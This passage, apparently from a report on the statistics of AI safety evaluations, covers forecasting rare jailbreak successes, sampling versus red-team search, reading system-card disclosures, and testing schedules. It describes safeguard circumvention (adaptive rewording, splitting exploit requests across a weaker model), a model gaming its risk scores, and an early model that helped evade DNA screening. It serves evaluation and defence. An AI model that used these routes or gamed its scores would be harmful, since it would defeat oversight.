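For example, suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million for the top prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the top prompt in 1,000. Then $-\ln Q$ is 13.8 for the first and 9.2 for the second, so the factor is 2/3.

| Number of prompts | $-\ln Q$ | Probability for the top prompt |
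|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The forecast for 100,000 prompts is about 1.7%. If the same line describes the prompts just below the top, sending each prompt once would produce at least one dangerous response roughly 10% of the time, because the risks from the other prompts add up.

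Small changes in the observed values have a large effect on the forecast. If the top prompt in 1,000 had a probability of 1 in 30,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.3%. If it had 1 in 3,000, the forecast would be 6.8%. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample instead of two, which helps, but they acknowledge that the forecast still depends heavily on which prompts are in the sample.

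Their case for the Gumbel type is partly an analogy. A language model's error falls along a similar power law as developers train it with more computing power, and picking the worst prompt from a larger and larger set is also a kind of optimisation. Their tests provide stronger evidence.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues wrote 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents and had an AI model generate 100,000 prompts for each. For four of Anthropic's older models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. Their baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores in the sample, not just the highest ten.

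The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure over all uses | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude means that the forecast for the highest probability was off by a factor of 50 on average, compared with 250 for the baseline. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average, so a developer who relies on a single forecast risks a very large error. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The average error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude when the sample grew from 100 to 1,000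 prompts.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of sampling responses and judging them. This shortcut takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest rate in the sample would stay the highest. That test went up to only 10,000 prompts and left out topics on which the model already complied often. Importance sampling could replace the shortcut, since it measures low rates on each sampled prompt with a reasonable amount of computation.

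The forecasts can also guide a search for dangerous prompts. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether a fixed budget would find a more dangerous prompt if spent on many prompts from a cheap AI model or on fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

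### When the line points to the wrong place

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecast's error into parts. On the score scale, and leaving out a small remainder,

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual highest score} \approx T + C - G.$$

$T$ is noise from the random draw of prompts. The method assumes that about one prompt in 100 would score above the highest of 100 scores, but the true rate could be one in 50 or one in 500. When a line is fitted through ten scores, this noise makes the forecast too high on average, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only a third of the time.

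$C$ comes from curvature. If the top of the distribution bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low, depending on which way it bends.

$G$ is never negative and is the most worrying part for safety. It appears when real use includes a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the sample lacks. Suppose that in the example above, one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works half the time. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the forecast for 100,000 prompts will still be 1.7%. But those 100,000 prompts will include about ten that use the trick, so the true highest probability will be at least 50%.

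If a sample doesn't include the trick, a model that falls for it and a model that always refuses it can give the same results, as with Srivastava's hidden triggers. Any forecast based on that sample alone, whatever curve it uses, will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 real messages, all marked as toxic, from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each message by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, fitting the line to samples of 44 messages. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where it fell furthest short, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model, with no clear trend by model size.

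These factors are probably larger than a careful evaluator would see, because 44 prompts is a small sample and each factor comes from the least favourable deployment size. The error can also change direction as the sample grows. On a similar score for one of the smaller models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 sampled prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by always adding the same safety margin.

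### Getting rare prompts into the sample

Evaluators can draw dangerous prompts more often and weight the results to correct for the oversampling, as importance sampling does for responses. But someone has to find such prompts first. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events that happen on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. For the rarest events, weighted searches over inputs often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero.

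Parulekar and Liu instead use *multilevel splitting*, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If one input in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes each later threshold, six thresholds are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a million. At each step, the method discards the inputs below the threshold, copies the rest and changes the copies slightly. Parulekar and Liu make these changes to the numbers that represent an input inside the model, because small changes to those are easier to control than changes to the text. The result depends on how well they have described the normal range of those numbers, and they tested the method only on tiny models with one to four layers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts related methods from physics to rare responses.

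Parulekar and Liu also show that the best estimator depends on which mistakes cost more. One common penalty for a forecast $\hat q$ of a true probability $q$ is

$$\frac{q}{\hat q} - \ln\frac{q}{\hat q} - 1.$$

A forecast ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. With penalties this uneven, a rival method that tended to overestimate could beat multilevel splitting, which usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An average error in orders of magnitude, like the 1.7 above, counts them equally. Underestimating is usually the worse mistake for a release decision, so an evaluator should report how often and by how much past forecasts were too low.

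### Training models to have predictable tails

Schwarzer and Niekum propose making forecasts more accurate by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small sample and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's risk from the sample, and adjust the model to reduce the error. Without further constraints, this training could reduce the error by making the model more dangerous on ordinary prompts. In one such run, where a model had to protect a password in a game, the highest chance of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk.

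With this protection, training cut the squared forecast error in the password game by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training, and the risk of a leak also fell sharply. On toxic user prompts, the first attempts damaged the models so badly that most replies consisted of asterisks. A gentler version left normal answers almost intact and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

The largest language model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters. Training needs risk scores for as many prompts as the simulated deployment contains. They tested the method only on new prompts of the kinds used in training, so it is unknown whether it would help with a trick that nobody thought to include. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply.

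### Prompts chosen by coverage or search

The forecast treats the highest of 100 scores as one that about 1 in 100 prompts would reach. This is reasonable only if the 100 prompts were drawn at random from those users will send, and the selection methods described earlier don't draw prompts that way.

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 random prompts, uses a search to find the 100 most dangerous and measures only those. In the example, the highest probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. If the evaluator ranks these prompts against the 100 measured instead of the 1,000 drawn, they count as the top 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 instead of the top 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. This error shifts the whole line by a factor of ten and raises the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to 6.5%.

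Coverage-based selection can cause the opposite error. If a pool of 1,000 prompts contains 50 near-copies of one dangerous prompt and the evaluator's 100 selected prompts include only one of them, that kind of prompt makes up 5% of the pool but only 1% of the sample. The forecast will therefore tend to be too low.

An evaluator who knows the inclusion probabilities can correct the line. In place of the rank of each score, the evaluator uses a weighted estimate of the share of prompts with a score of at least $x$,

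$$\hat S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\psi_i \ge x]}{\pi_i}.$$

In the earlier example of weighted sampling, suspicious prompts had a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 18, so the highest score represents 2 prompts in 1,000 if it came from a suspicious prompt and 18 if it did not. The position of the top point on the line then depends heavily on which group that prompt came from, so the forecast will be less stable than one would expect from ten points. Jones and colleagues tested only random samples, so the accuracy of the corrected version is unknown. Prompts that a greedy algorithm or an adaptive search picked with certainty have no usable weights, so the evaluator should draw a separate random sample for the forecast.

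### Attackers who adapt

A forecast for 100,000 random prompts applies to users who send prompts without learning from the replies. Jones and colleagues say they don't cover attackers who adjust their prompts to the model.

Even a simple attacker can do much better than a random user. An attacker who finds the prompt with the 1.7% rate and sends it 100 times has a more than 80% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can also reword a request. In a test on 100 of Angell and colleagues' requests, with 100 attempts at each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests, and to 61% when they used the most dangerous of 25 rewordings of each. Those rewordings weren't designed to get around the safeguards, so an attacker whose rewordings were could presumably succeed more often.

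Attackers also send different kinds of prompts from ordinary users, and a forecast can be very sensitive to the difference. When Schwarzer and Niekum sampled only the mildest type of password attack and forecast the result for stronger types, the typical error rose from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. They also prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sets of prompts that are almost identical by standard statistical measures can have very different worst cases.

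Searching for failures directly doesn't provide an upper bound either. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can turn up prompts too unusual for anyone to send, and can miss dangerous ones outside the area it covers. A dangerous prompt found by a search shows what a determined attacker can already do, while the forecast estimates what will happen by accident among many ordinary users. If the forecast is 1.7% and a search has found a prompt that works 80% of the time, the developer should use the 80% figure when deciding whether the safeguards can withstand an attack.

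## Dividing the budget and reporting the result

An evaluator can use one budget both to estimate the average rate with a random sample and to search for the worst cases, as long as the two sets of results stay separate.

### One procedure for both

1. Write down the decision, the quantity it depends on and the result that would change it.
2. Sort the pool into strata by risk area and, within each area, by predicted success rate. Give every stratum a minimum number of runs.
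3. Divide the rest of the sample's runs by Neyman allocation, and draw tasks at random within each stratum.
4. Spend a separate share of the budget on search, including repeats of the best finds.
5. Stop when a rule written before the first run says so.

Evaluators don't always make the first step public. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing Anthropic's November system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached the next biology threshold but asked what score would have reached it. By contrast, METR (2026) opened its September summary on Claude Opus 5.5 with the two claims it was trying to assess: whether using the model would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

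The minimum in step 2 depends on what the evaluator wants to say about each stratum. Seeing any variation within a stratum takes at least two runs. If five runs produce no successes, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average success rate in that stratum is below 45%. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 runs without a success.

The search may use the sample's results, but the cases it finds must not be added to the sample, because their inclusion probabilities are unknown. It also helps to guide the search with something other than the surrogate used to sort tasks into strata, such as expert advice. Otherwise, a dangerous task that the surrogate underrates will get few runs in both the sample and the search.

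The simplest stopping rule for the sample is to complete the planned number of runs. An evaluator who wants to stop earlier needs a confidence sequence. The search can stop at any time. If a confirmed success settles the decision, the evaluator can also stop the sample but should not then report an average with an ordinary confidence interval.

### Seventy sampled runs and thirty search runs

Suppose the evaluator has 100 runs for the invented pool of 1,000 hacking tasks, and the surrogate has sorted the tasks correctly into the groups with success rates of 1%, 20% and 80%. The sample gets 70 runs, with at least five per stratum. The minimum only affects the ten most dangerous tasks, which would otherwise get two runs. Neyman allocation divides the other 65 runs into 46 for the 1% tasks and 19 for the 20% tasks. The standard error is

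$$\sqrt{0.9^2\,\frac{0.0099}{46} + 0.09^2\,\frac{0.16}{19} + 0.01^2\,\frac{0.16}{5}} \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Using all 100 runs for the sample would have lowered it to 1.3 points, so the search costs little precision.

Say the sample produces no successes on the 1% tasks, four on the 20% tasks and four on the 80% tasks. The estimated average is

$$0.9 \times \frac{0}{46} + 0.09 \times \frac{4}{19} + 0.01 \times \frac{4}{5} \approx 2.7\%.$$

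The evaluator has to estimate the standard error from the results. If a stratum has no successes, the usual formula treats its variance as zero and gives a standard error of 0.9 points, which is too low. A stratum will often have no successes, since 46 runs of the 1% tasks have a 63% chance of producing none. The evaluator should therefore also report that the rate in this stratum could be as high as 6.3%, which would raise the average by 5.7 points.

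The search uses 20 runs to try each of the ten riskiest tasks twice, and 16 of those runs succeed. It then repeats one task ten more times, with eight successes. In total, 24 of the 30 search runs succeed.

It would be a serious mistake to pool the two parts. A uniform sample of 70 tasks would produce 2.45 successes on average, so adding the search would give

$$\frac{2.45 + 24}{100} \approx 26\%,$$

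when the true average is 3.5%. With 50 sampled runs and 50 search runs at the same success rates, the pooled figure would be 42%. The model is identical in both cases, and only the split of the budget has changed.

The two results belong in separate columns.

| | Random sample | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 70 | 30 |
| Choice of tasks | At random within three strata: 46, 19 and 5 runs | The ten riskiest tasks twice each, then ten repeats of one |
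| Successes | 0, 4 and 4 | 16 of 20, then 8 of 10 repeats |
| Result | Average rate of about 2.7% | One task with a rate of at least 49% |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 0.9 points, plus up to 5.7 points from the stratum without successes | 95% confidence, from the ten repeats only |
| Question left open | How high the worst-case rate is | How common such tasks are |

### Changing the split

The right split depends on the decision. The table gives reasonable starting points for 100 runs, based on judgement rather than experiment. The last column shows the standard error of the average in the invented pool, assuming accurate strata in every row but the last.

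| Purpose | Random sample | Search | Repeats of chosen tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and worst cases, as above | 70 | 20 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| Routine comparison of two versions | 85 | 10 | 5 | 1.4 points |
| Threshold decision | 40 | 30 | 30 | 2.1 points |
| First look at a new risk | 50 | 40 | 10 | 2.6 points |

In a routine comparison, most of the budget should go to the sample, and both versions should run the same tasks. The search share can go to tasks on which the old version was dangerous, to see whether the new one still is. With 85 sampled runs per version, the difference between them still has a standard error of about 2 points, so a change would have to be around 4 points to be distinguishable from noise. That is more than the average rate in the invented pool. An evaluator who cares about smaller changes should include more tasks of middling difficulty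 in the sample and report the result as a comparison on those tasks. Some expensive tests may not be worth repeating. For instance, when a new model doesn't advance the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic may omit trials that measure how much a model helps people.

A threshold decision usually depends on whether the model can do a few difficult things and how reliably it does them, and rarely on its average score across the pool. More runs should therefore go to unsolved tasks and tasks that mark the threshold, with enough repeats to estimate each success rate.

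When a risk is new, evaluators have no earlier results to predict success rates from, and nobody knows yet how well the judge works. The evaluator can draw tasks at random from each cluster of similar tasks, in proportion to the cluster's size, and have an expert read every run. The early runs will probably reveal broken tasks and grading errors. After fixing those, the evaluator should estimate the average success rate from a fresh draw.

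### Signs of trouble

Before reporting the results, the evaluator may find that a few weights dominate the estimate. In the worked example, each 1% task in the sample stands for about 20 tasks, so a single success would raise the estimated average by 2 points. An expert should check that run for a grading error, and the evaluator should draw more tasks from the same stratum if the budget allows. The report should give the new estimate next to the original one, because replacing an estimate only when it is surprisingly high would bias the average downwards. Capping the weight of a genuine success would also bias it downwards.

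The surrogate may also put tasks that earlier models solved into the lowest-risk stratum. If it does, it will probably make similar mistakes about the new model. The sample drawn so far is still unbiased but less precise than planned. The evaluator should switch to proportional allocation for the remaining runs and stop using the surrogate to guide the search. Testing the search on known failures will show whether it misses the same kinds of cases.

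A third check is to recalculate the average with each stratum left out. In the invented pool, removing the ten most dangerous tasks lowers the true average from 3.5% to 2.7%. If the decision threshold were 3%, including those ten tasks would push the average over it. Whoever assembled the pool could just as easily have written 20 such tasks, which would have raised the average to 4.3%. When one stratum affects the average this much, the evaluator should give it more runs, report its rate separately and ask whether its share of the pool matches its share of real use.

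New types of failure may still be appearing when the budget runs out. If so, the evaluator should extend the search if possible, and avoid describing the highest rate found so far as the worst case. In a simple random sample, the chance that the next run will show a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of runs (the Good–Turing estimate). If three types have each appeared once in 70 runs, the chance is about 4%. Tasks based on the new types belong in the next version of the pool, since adding them to the current one would change the average that the sample was meant to estimate.

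### What developers and testers disclose

Reports published in 2026 often give the number of tasks and runs, but less consistently include the reasons for choosing those tasks and the uncertainty in the results.

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 attempted each of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench five times in each of two setups, and built full exploits in 222 of the 410 runs (54%). Readers can estimate the uncertainty from these counts. The standard error would be 2.5 percentage points if all 410 runs were independent. If results on the same flaw had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 5.8 points when using the 54% to estimate the success rate on similar flaws.

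Another test, OSS-Fuzz, used about 830 starting points from 228 open-source projects, all with inputs already known to cause a crash. Mythos 5.1 got the top score on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a step up from both other models. But if successes are independent, the difference between 17 and 13 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{17+13} \approx 5.5$, so the gain over Mythos 5 could easily be luck, while the gain over Opus 5 is much clearer.

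Anthropic also publishes an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. To get the interval, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This is a useful way to show how much the choice of benchmarks matters, but the interval is probably too narrow, because any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks. For a plain average of $n$ scores with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance between such subsets is

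$$\frac{\sigma^2}{0.8n}\,(1-0.8) = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

so their spread is only half the standard error. The index is more complicated than an average, so the exact factor may differ.

The same card reports searches for ways around Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards separately from the benchmark scores. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers did get a working exploit by splitting the work into requests that looked harmless and using a weaker model to help. The hours and request count help readers judge the search, but its recall on a model with known weaknesses, meaning the share of them it finds, would help more.

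The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a much narrower question. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

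Twelve successes in 12 runs show with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78%. For GPT-6 Astra, the lower limit is 76% if the stopped run doesn't count and 66% if it counts as a failure, which is why evaluators should report discarded runs. All the runs were on one network, so neither figure measures what share of other networks the models could break into. The conditions also favoured the attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The result is still strong evidence for a threshold decision, since the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated \$50 of computing.

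SecureBio tests AI models for biological risks, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear timeline. SecureBio got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and finished on November 13, four days before the public release. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio told OpenAI and received an updated version, which refused all of them. The published summary gives both results, so readers can see that the final version differs from the one SecureBio first tested.

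The early version also scored about 61% on a set of difficult virology questions, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. The scores in SecureBio's chart are based on at least ten passes over the questions, which reduces the noise between runs but not the error from the choice of questions. The scores also leave out refused answers, so two models that refuse different questions are scored on slightly different sets of questions, which could explain part of a three-point gap. SecureBio's full report includes a review of the assessment against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent testing.

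The source of the tasks also matters. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built the test from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics. Because the results were unpublished, the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But results from the same laboratory may be similar, so the test could provide less information than 21 independent cases would.

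Outsiders often can't check the numbers. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of the strongest results in that card, because they depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The analysis found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Independent testers also depend on developers. For its latest pre-release summary, on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the text. METR discloses this and describes its uncertainty in words, which is reasonable when there are too few tasks for a meaningful standard error.

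### How often to test

Even a well-designed evaluation describes only the models that existed when it took place. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when testing doesn't keep up. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and set a threshold at 5. If $r(u)$ is the rate at which tests detect danger at level $u$, the chance of having missed the crossing by the time models reach level $y$ is

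$$\exp\!\left(-\int_5^{y} r(u)\,du\right).$$

With a constant rate of 0.5, the chance of still having missed the threshold at level 10 is 8%. If the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests, the chance rises to 41%. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested range, the chance exceeds 80%.

The model doesn't include a testing schedule, but halving the amount of testing per step of progress would halve $r$. If $r$ is constant, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the chance of missing the crossing from 8% to 29%. Faster progress also lowers $r$ if the amount of testing per month stays the same. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which would lower $r$ further.

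Evaluators can run out of harder tests quickly. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit from testing alone. AISI built its series of harder networks after a model completed an earlier network in April, and by December two models had solved the hardest in the series. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers, and warn that starting late requires spending more in less time. Their numbers are only illustrative because they found no reliable way to work out $r$ from real evaluations.

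A simpler calculation helps with the calendar. Suppose an evaluator tests every $T$ months and each round has a probability $d$ of detecting a dangerous capability that is present. If the capability appears at a random time, the next round is $T/2$ months away on average, and each round that misses it adds another $T$. The average delay is

$$T\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right).$$

The table applies this to a budget of 60 runs a year, when each run has a 5% chance of showing the capability.

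| Rounds per year | Runs per round | Chance of detection per round | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 95% | 6.6 months |
| 2 | 30 | 79% | 4.6 months |
| 4 | 15 | 54% | 4.1 months |
| 12 | 5 | 23% | 3.9 months |

Going from one round a year to four saves two and a half months without any extra runs, while monthly rounds save almost no more time. If each round requires fixed work, such as setting up the test environment, quarterly testing would probably beat monthly testing. But because each quarterly round is small, it misses the capability almost half the time, so an evaluator shouldn't be reassured by one round that finds nothing. A major new model also needs its own evaluation before release, regardless of the schedule.

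### A reporting checklist

An evaluator should report:

- the decision, the quantity estimated and the result that would have changed the decision
- where the pool came from, its size, and which tasks were removed and why
- how the sample was drawn, with the strata or inclusion probabilities
- the number of runs planned, completed and discarded, with reasons
- the model version, safeguards, tools and limits on time or spending
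- who or what graded the runs, and how often experts disagreed
- the average with its uncertainty, and whether it covers only this pool or similar tasks too
- the search in a separate place, with its effort, confirmed finds and recall on known failures
- any signs of trouble and any changes to the plan after testing began
- what access the tester had, and who could edit the report
- the date of the test and what will trigger the next one
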